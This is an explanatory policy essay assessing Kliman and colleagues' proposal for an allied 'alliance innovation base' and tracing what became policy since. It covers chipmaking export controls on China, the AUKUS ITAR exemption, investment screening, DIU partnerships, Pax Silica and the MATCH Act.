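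The United States can sometimes close a gap by itself, because its rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. In May 2020, two months after CNAS published the report, the Commerce Department restricted foreign factories from using American tools to make chips for Huawei. British officials concluded that they could no longer rely on Huawei's supplies, so Britain reversed its policy on the company that July. Washington had paid Britain nothing. This is evidence against the claim that allies must receive benefits, although the method works only where the United States controls something that others can't replace.

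### What would allies want in return?

Kliman and colleagues expected most allies to hesitate to restrict technology because they may lose exports, investment, university income, Chinese students and tourists. China may also punish them. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, China boycotted Norwegian salmon for nearly seven years.

American policy did little to offset these costs. The officials who ran joint technology projects seldom worked with those who negotiated over export controls. ITAR, the American rules on exporting and re-exporting defence technology, even discouraged cooperation. Allied companies kept their best work at home, fearing that one American modification would bring it under Washington's control.

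Existing international bodies had limits. A research programme among the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, worked well partly because it was exclusive. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of sensitive exports, included most allies but also Russia, and could change its lists only by consensus.

To find out what allies wanted, Kliman and his coauthors conducted nearly 40 off-the-record interviews with officials, military officers, businesspeople, investors and academics. They wrote case studies of four countries and visited all of them except Australia.

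| Country | Main security worry | What it could offer | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | China, including its technology and economic pressure | The world's third-largest research budget, credibility with other allies and missile production | Wider markets, a new flagship project with America and joint export controls on China |
| Australia | China, including its influence over politicians | Intelligence on academic spying, large weapons ranges and rare earth minerals | Access to defence markets and better treatment for meeting protection standards |
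| Israel | Iran and the armed groups it supports | Startups, technology with civilian and military uses, and testing in active operations | Closer security ties with America and an alternative to Huawei's 5G |
| Norway | Russia | Small drones, remote weapons stations, undersea vehicles and Arctic testing | Defence exports and simpler rules |

The four also differed in how well they protected technology. Japan had just lowered the foreign stake that triggers a review from 10 percent to 1 percent in twelve sectors. Israel planned to screen investments but exempt its commercial technology companies, where Chinese investors were active. Australia had written guidelines to help universities spot foreign interference, after hosting more researchers linked to the Chinese military than any other Five Eyes country.

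Japan's government paid for the report, and Norway's government arranged a study tour for it. The authors acknowledged both and said the views were their own. The funding matters because they called Japan the ally best placed to help and devoted a group of recommendations to it. The most important of these, joint controls on chipmaking machines, had already appeared in CNAS's assessment for Congress three months earlier, so Japanese money doesn't explain it. The interviews with unnamed people are a bigger problem, because readers can't check them and officials had reason to describe their country's wishes favorably.

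Kliman and colleagues thought that a design acceptable to these four countries would suit many more. But none of the four belongs to the European Union, whose members do almost half of the research in OECD countries other than the United States and make many decisions about trade and digital regulation jointly. Kliman and colleagues discussed German and British reluctance over Huawei, but they did not study an EU government in as much detail as the four.

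### A loose web of small projects

From the case studies they drew five principles for the alliance innovation base:

- Build it from many small arrangements, some between two countries and others among several. America need not belong to every one.
- Reward allies economically when they tighten investment screening, export controls or checks on research partnerships.
- Work on narrow problems, so that allies need not agree on who the main enemy is.
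- Make sure everyone gains quickly, to weaken each country's habit of spending and buying at home.
- Involve politicians, companies and the public from the start.

Surveillance is one area where the third principle could work. Japan watches Chinese ships, Norway watches Russian ones and Israel watches Iran. All three would benefit from cheaper sensors and better software for sorting sensor data, whatever they think of one another's enemies. Kliman and colleagues also suggested joint work on 5G, rare earths, secure chips, online disinformation, military networks and shared government data, which companies could use to develop AI.

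This is a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't work as well for export controls. Israel can build a sensor with Japan without treating China as a threat, but restricting sales to China would clearly target China and have an immediate cost. Economic rewards would have to make the restrictions worthwhile, and the authors did not estimate how large those rewards would need to be. In April 2020, The Diplomat's *Can the US Practice Knowledge Statecraft Again?* compared the plan with the Cold War system in which America, Western Europe and Japan shared investment and innovation while keeping technology from the Soviet Union. The reviewer noted that China would be much harder to contain because it has a huge home market and many more connections to the world economy.

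### How was this different from a club of democracies?

Later in 2020, Foreign Affairs' *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020) proposed a more formal group of technologically advanced democracies, the T-12. Jared Cohen, who ran a Google unit called Jigsaw, wrote the article with Richard Fontaine, Kliman's chief executive at CNAS. The group would "regain the initiative in global technology competition" (quoted in Politico, 2020) and promote its members' own norms. Le Grand Continent (2021) listed eleven proposed members besides the United States: France, Germany, Britain, Finland, Sweden, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Israel, India and Japan.

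The same month, Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues (2020) published a more detailed plan, *Common Code*, with researchers from German and Japanese think tanks. The proposed group would have ten members: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The European Union would take part without a vote. The group would have no treaty, leaders would meet once a year, and decisions would be made by consensus. Rasser and colleagues left India out at first because Indian officials had seemed uninterested.

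Which countries belong in a technology alliance depends on its purpose. The T-12 omitted the Netherlands, although Dutch machines are essential to any control on chipmaking. *Common Code* included the Netherlands but left out Israel, which could join individual projects. Norway, one of Kliman's four case studies, belonged to neither group. These choices matter less in a loose network, because a country can join the projects where it is useful and skip the rest.

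A club can write common rules on surveillance technology or take a joint position in the bodies that set technical standards, which separate small projects can't easily do. But *Common Code* would give every member a veto, and Kliman and colleagues had just criticised the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members also have vetoes, for being slow. A veto is less dangerous among ten democracies than in a group that includes Russia, but one reluctant government could still block a decision.

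Kliman does not seem to have called for an "alliance of democracies" himself. He did not co-write *Common Code*, which belonged to a separate CNAS project. He came closest in two other works. The assessment for Congress, which had thirteen authors, proposed a standing group of advanced democracies. *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* said at its end that the web it proposed could eventually be "a proving ground for something more: a technology alliance", and cited other CNAS researchers for the idea. A similar phrase appeared on the CNAS website in October 2021 as the title of Observer Research Foundation's *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies* (2021), but nothing connects that article to Kliman, who had left for Hermeus the month before.

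### Who gets left out?

In late 2020, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the best case against such clubs in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* He pointed out that a group of ten or twelve mostly Western countries would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where much of the competition with China takes place. He also thought the proposed agendas were too broad, since denying China advanced chips and spreading democratic norms require different partners and kinds of work.

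Kliman's narrow projects address the complaint about breadth but don't help Kenya, because he designed the alliance innovation base for allies. His 2019 proposal for a digital fund dealt with developing countries separately. *Common Code* would let outsiders join particular efforts, but the founding members would still set the agenda. Pax Silica, a more recent American-led effort to secure supplies for chips and AI, has dropped the democratic test without solving this problem. Hindustan Times (2025) reported that it had brought in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but both are rich and unlike the countries Feldstein was worried about.

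### Can Europe and America agree?

Feldstein also doubted that the United States and the European Union could agree on privacy, data and the regulation of technology companies. The EU holds much of the authority over these questions, so choosing two or three European countries for a club would bypass the people who decide. At the launch of *Common Code*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, feared that "peeling off individual EU member states" would weaken Europe as a whole, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). Kliman's separate deals with individual allies carry the same risk. Fontaine acknowledged at the event that democracies disagree about privacy and free speech, but thought the competition with China was too important to wait.

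The disagreement has since become worse. GMF's technology programme described 2025 as a "tempestuous year" in which Washington and Brussels clashed over EU digital rules and their effect on American companies. Alina Polyakova, who heads the think tank CEPA, replied in *On Tech, the West Drifts Apart While China Sprints Ahead* that neither side could win alone, and urged Europe to stop burdening its startups with regulation. She is asking Europe to give up some of its rules for the sake of cooperation, which is hard to accept for Europeans who see those rules as protection against American companies.

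### Can allies rely on Washington?

Kliman and colleagues focused mostly on whether allies would do their part. Since then, the United States itself has become a bigger obstacle to cooperation. In an undated brief that probably predates the recent quarrels, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that 80 percent of the allied and partner officials it surveyed said their countries considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. By 2026, Polyakova was warning in *Meeting China's Tech Challenge* that American pressure over trade, defence and technology had made allies afraid of losing access to American cloud computing and payment services. President Trump's threats over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, had strained relations further.

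Washington has also weakened its request that allies give up sales to China. In January 2026, GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026) reported that the administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia had to certify that American buyers had enough chips, and the Chinese buyers could not use theirs for military purposes, a condition difficult to enforce. An ally whose companies lose Chinese business at Washington's request has reason to ask why Nvidia may keep its Chinese customers.

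Polyakova replies that a split would leave both America and its allies trying to catch up with China. That gives them a reason to cooperate, though it doesn't give the allies a reason to trust American promises. A loose network would probably survive this lack of trust better than one centred on Washington, because Japan and Norway could test a weapon together or share research without American approval. But Washington would control, and could withdraw, the main rewards that Kliman and colleagues proposed for protecting technology: easier investment in the United States, freedom from ITAR licences and better access to the American defence market.

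## What did Kliman propose, and what became policy?

Kliman and colleagues made seventeen recommendations, in five groups, for building the alliance innovation base. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have since restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the United States has exempted two allies from many ITAR licensing requirements. The other proposals have had less success.

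| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the American toolkit | More money for military offices that look for foreign technology; technology scouting by defence attachés; taking the Defense Innovation Unit abroad |
| Build allies' awareness and capacity | Sharing lists of sensitive technologies and risky Chinese institutions; publicising China's methods; helping allied agencies and universities protect research |
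| Launch new platforms | Joint innovation funds; shared military test sites; an international centre for founding companies |
| Create incentives for protection | Easier investment in the United States; an "ITAR Free Zone"; looser "Buy American" rules |
| Use the alliance with Japan | A seminar on hard problems; a joint innovation fund; pooled government data; limits on selling chipmaking machines to China; talks on research integrity |

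Kliman and colleagues thought Congress would almost certainly refuse to relax the Buy American Act, which favours domestic producers in government purchasing, and left the idea out of their executive summary. In 2022 the Biden administration tightened the rules instead, raising the share of American parts that a product needs to count as domestic. This matters less for weapons, because the Pentagon already waives the act for many goods from all four countries in the case studies.

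The proposal for shared test sites fared better. Kliman and colleagues had suggested using Australia's Woomera range for hypersonics. In November 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia agreed to pool ranges and data for testing hypersonic weapons, with up to six flight campaigns by 2028.

### Chipmaking machines

A chip factory deposits thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, prints patterns on them with light, etches the patterns and inspects the result. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. American firms are strong in equipment for deposition, etching and inspection, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them.

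Kliman and colleagues wanted the United States and Japan to agree on restrictions first, because together they were more likely to persuade the Netherlands. They did not specify which chipmaking machines to restrict, although that choice matters more than the three countries' 90 percent share of the market. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, but a factory that can't buy an American etching machine may be able to buy a Japanese one.

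The most important restriction was already in place. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government withheld the export licence under American pressure. Broader controls followed:

- In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.
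- In January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement, which they did not publish. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines, the generation before EUV.
- In October 2023 the United States extended its rules to two older ASML models if the buyer was an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch took over the licensing of those models in September 2024.
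- In December 2024 the United States added 24 types of equipment and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new rules on foreign-made machines. The Dutch added more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

This was the coalition Kliman wanted, but Washington built it differently, acting alone first and then pressing the other two governments to follow. Neither government announced a reward for doing so. The resemblance also doesn't prove that Kliman influenced the policy. CNAS had proposed the same controls to Congress in December 2019, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created, proposed them again in March 2021.

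### Did the controls slow China down?

Export controls probably slowed China's progress on the most advanced chips. In 2023 SMIC made a processor for a Huawei phone with "7-nanometre" technology, about five years after Taiwan's TSMC began producing chips of that generation. By the end of 2025 SMIC had improved its process somewhat, while TSMC was starting on 2-nanometre chips, several generations ahead. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips in 2025, while Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, according to June testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department.

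But SMIC was behind before any of these controls, so they explain only part of the gap. The loss of EUV probably explains more than the later rules do, and it came before *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* was published.

Chinese companies also stocked up, buying $38 billion of equipment from five leading American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House committee on competition with China. Many of these purchases were legal. The committee found that differences between the three countries' rules let Japanese and Dutch firms supply some Chinese customers that American firms could not, the kind of gap Kliman had warned about.

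The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from domestic toolmakers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The controls may have delayed China for some years while encouraging the growth of toolmakers that could eventually make the controls ineffective.

### From persuasion to a deadline

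Congress is now close to forcing the allies to fill the remaining gaps. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give them 150 days to adopt controls comparable to America's on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to equipment from any country that had not done so.

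In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Two of the three concern AI chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. The negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. The defence bill had not yet become law.

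The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act went "way too far". If Congress passes the bill, he will ask the American administration not to enforce it, Stan reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). He also objects that the bill covers machines that can't make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

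Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own stake because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said European controls were effective and there was no leakage. This seems to contradict the House committee, but both could be right if Europeans enforce their own rules well and those rules cover less than the American ones.

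The act has the aim Kliman recommended but relies on a threat, whereas he wanted to offer rewards. The threat is credible because ASML depends on American components, including light sources that its subsidiary makes in San Diego. But Washington also needs allied governments to investigate buyers, share intelligence and watch university partnerships, and it can't easily force them to do that work well.

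### An ITAR Free Zone

When Kliman and his co-authors wrote, ITAR gave broad exemptions to Canada and some special treatment to Britain and Australia. It treated other allies much the same, regardless of how well they protected technology. If a Norwegian company put a controlled American sensor in a drone, it could need U.S. government approval before transferring the drone to an Australian partner.

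Kliman and colleagues proposed waiving these licences for any ally that met defined standards for protecting technology. The waiver would cover trade with the United States and transfers between qualifying allies, so the Norwegian company could deal with the Australian one directly. They warned that this would require "wrenching bureaucratic changes" in Washington.

Australia and Britain got a version of it through AUKUS, the pact they made with the United States in September 2021 to build nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. In December 2023 Congress authorised an exemption for the two countries if they had export controls comparable to America's and gave American exporters similar freedom. Australia rewrote its law in early 2024, creating criminal offences for passing on controlled technology without permission. The State Department certified both countries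 that August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

This is very close to the bargain Kliman described, since two allies tightened their protection and got easier trade in return. The exemption also covers transfers between approved users in the three countries. But it excludes a long list of sensitive technologies, and companies must be approved before they can use it. The Australian government estimated that it would cover more than 70 percent of ITAR-controlled American defence exports to Australia.

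Kliman's zone would have been open to any ally that met the standard, including Japan, Israel and Norway. Congress wrote the AUKUS exemption for Australia and Britain, which already shared America's most sensitive intelligence. Extending it to Japan would be harder, because Japan would have to satisfy Congress about its security rules without that long history of intelligence sharing.

A zone can also create new barriers to working with people outside it. Australian researchers feared that the offences would complicate work with colleagues from elsewhere, so the government exempted citizens of 25 friendly countries from some of the restrictions.

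The AUKUS submarine deal gave Congress a much stronger reason to act than a think tank could. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official who reviewed part of Kliman's draft, had also argued for freer defence trade among the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia before Kliman did.

### Easier investment for trusted allies

In February 2020 the Treasury began exempting certain Australian, Canadian and British investors from CFIUS's security reviews of minority stakes. It called the three countries "excepted states" because they screened investments well themselves and cooperated with Washington.

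Kliman and colleagues saw two weaknesses. Other allies didn't know how to qualify, and even an excepted investor still faced review if it wanted control of an American company. They recommended publishing the standards and drawing up a "white list" of major investors who posed little risk and would be allowed to buy controlling stakes without a security review. The list would start with investors from the excepted states and grow as more countries qualified.

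The Treasury added New Zealand to its white list in January 2022, so the list then covered all of the Five Eyes. It left out Japan, which had tightened its own screening and was the ally Kliman relied on most. That exclusion mattered when Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, tried to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase on security grounds in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies gave the US government a "golden share" with a veto over some decisions. If Japan had been on the list, Biden might have had no review on which to base his decision, and few presidents would give up the power to block the sale of a famous steelmaker.

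The policy closest to the white list came from the Trump administration. In February 2025 the president ordered a "fast track" for investors from certain allied and partner countries, provided they kept their distance from China and other adversaries. In May the Treasury announced a portal to gather information on known investors before they proposed a deal. The fast track would speed up reviews, whereas Kliman wanted to waive them for listed investors. It also rewards investors for avoiding China, while the excepted-state rule rewards governments for screening investments well.

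### The Defense Innovation Unit abroad

The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to buy technology from companies that don't normally sell weapons. It uses a special contracting authority to pay for prototypes without the years of paperwork that deter startups. Allies wanted to copy it, but its few staff were under pressure to show results at home. By 2020 its foreign work consisted of little more than a British liaison officer and some contacts with a similar unit in London.

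Kliman and colleagues recommended that the DIU first make regular visits to allied countries to meet startups, and later open one or more permanent offices abroad. This would give the Pentagon access to companies it might otherwise miss, and give those companies a customer much larger than their own armed forces.

The DIU became more international, mainly through joint programmes. In 2023 it began working with its Indian counterpart under INDUS-X, which gave startups from both countries problems to solve, such as communicating underwater. In 2024 it joined British and Australian agencies in a competition for electronic warfare technology under AUKUS. By then Congress had raised the DIU's budget to nearly $1 billion a year, which eased the shortage of money and staff. Competitions are cheaper than foreign offices and easier to end, but they are less useful to a small company that needs someone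 nearby to explain American contracts after it wins.

According to his biography at the German Marshall Fund, the Navy activated Kliman as a reservist in 2025 to advance the DIU's global partnerships, so he helped carry out an idea he had recommended five years earlier. His service doesn't show that his advice started the main programmes, which were already running when he arrived.

### Pooling government data

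The proposal most relevant to AI was to pool Japanese and American government data. AI systems learn from data, and Kliman and his colleagues thought Chinese companies had more of it because of China's huge online population and weak privacy rules. They suggested that Washington and Tokyo combine selected datasets, with personal details removed, and let companies and researchers from both countries use them. They hoped the data pool would become the alliance's next showpiece after the two countries finished developing a missile interceptor. They admitted that governments didn't yet have a secure platform for sharing such data with each other, and they didn't say which datasets to include.

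The two governments have since cooperated on AI in other ways. In April 2024 they announced partnerships between American and Japanese universities, with $110 million from companies including Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, agreed to work together on AI for science. In October 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology agreement that includes AI. These arrangements bring together researchers, money and computing power, but they don't create the shared store of government records that Kliman proposed.

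The case for the pool has also changed. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 learned mainly from text on the open internet, which American companies could collect without an agreement with Japan. The pool would not have cancelled China's data advantage, because government records are a poor substitute for the shopping and browsing data of hundreds of millions of Chinese users. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because someone can often identify them by combining datasets.

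Shared data can be extremely valuable in science, however. Since 2003 American, Japanese and European centres have jointly run the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, its AI system for predicting protein shapes. This supports Kliman's belief in pooling, but the collection is open to everyone, including Chinese scientists. Restricting a pool to two countries would protect their advantage but lose contributions from everyone else.

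### Pax Silica and the sale of American AI

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, has a similar purpose to the alliance innovation base but concentrates on supply chains. Its members promise to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, seven countries initially signed the Pax Silica declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Three of the four countries in Kliman's case studies were among these founders. By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories.

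Like Kliman, Pax Silica's organisers emphasise what members can gain. They held a summit in Washington in June 2026 where officials from at least two dozen countries met investors and technology companies. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, as the project's architect. Reducing dependence on China is an explicit aim. But signing doesn't earn a country an ITAR waiver or easier investment, so Pax Silica lacks the direct exchange of protection for benefits that Kliman thought necessary.

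Joining Pax Silica has not protected the Netherlands from the threat of American controls on ASML, its most valuable company. The Netherlands joined in June 2026. Martindale, in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (2026), considered this important because the world's chipmakers depend on ASML. That same month, the Dutch government was lobbying against the MATCH Act.

Pax Silica has also taken a position on AI regulation. At the June summit, the State Department published a separate declaration that commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF counts 35 countries that support it. Kliman's loose network would have let allies work together without resolving their differences over regulation. China has its own initiative, the World AI Cooperation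 Organisation, and IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warns that the rivalry could produce two separate digital worlds.

The American AI Exports Program resembles Kliman's Digital Development Fund more than his plan for allies. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data centres, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. They must name the countries they want to sell to and explain how much of the hardware is made in the United States. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and other agencies can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

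In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (2026), Fedasiuk favours exporting American computing power to everyone but China. An ally that buys a complete package gets capable technology quickly, but only as a customer, whereas Kliman wanted allies to help develop the technology. A programme that treated Ericsson's networks or Japanese chipmaking materials as part of the package would be closer to what he proposed.
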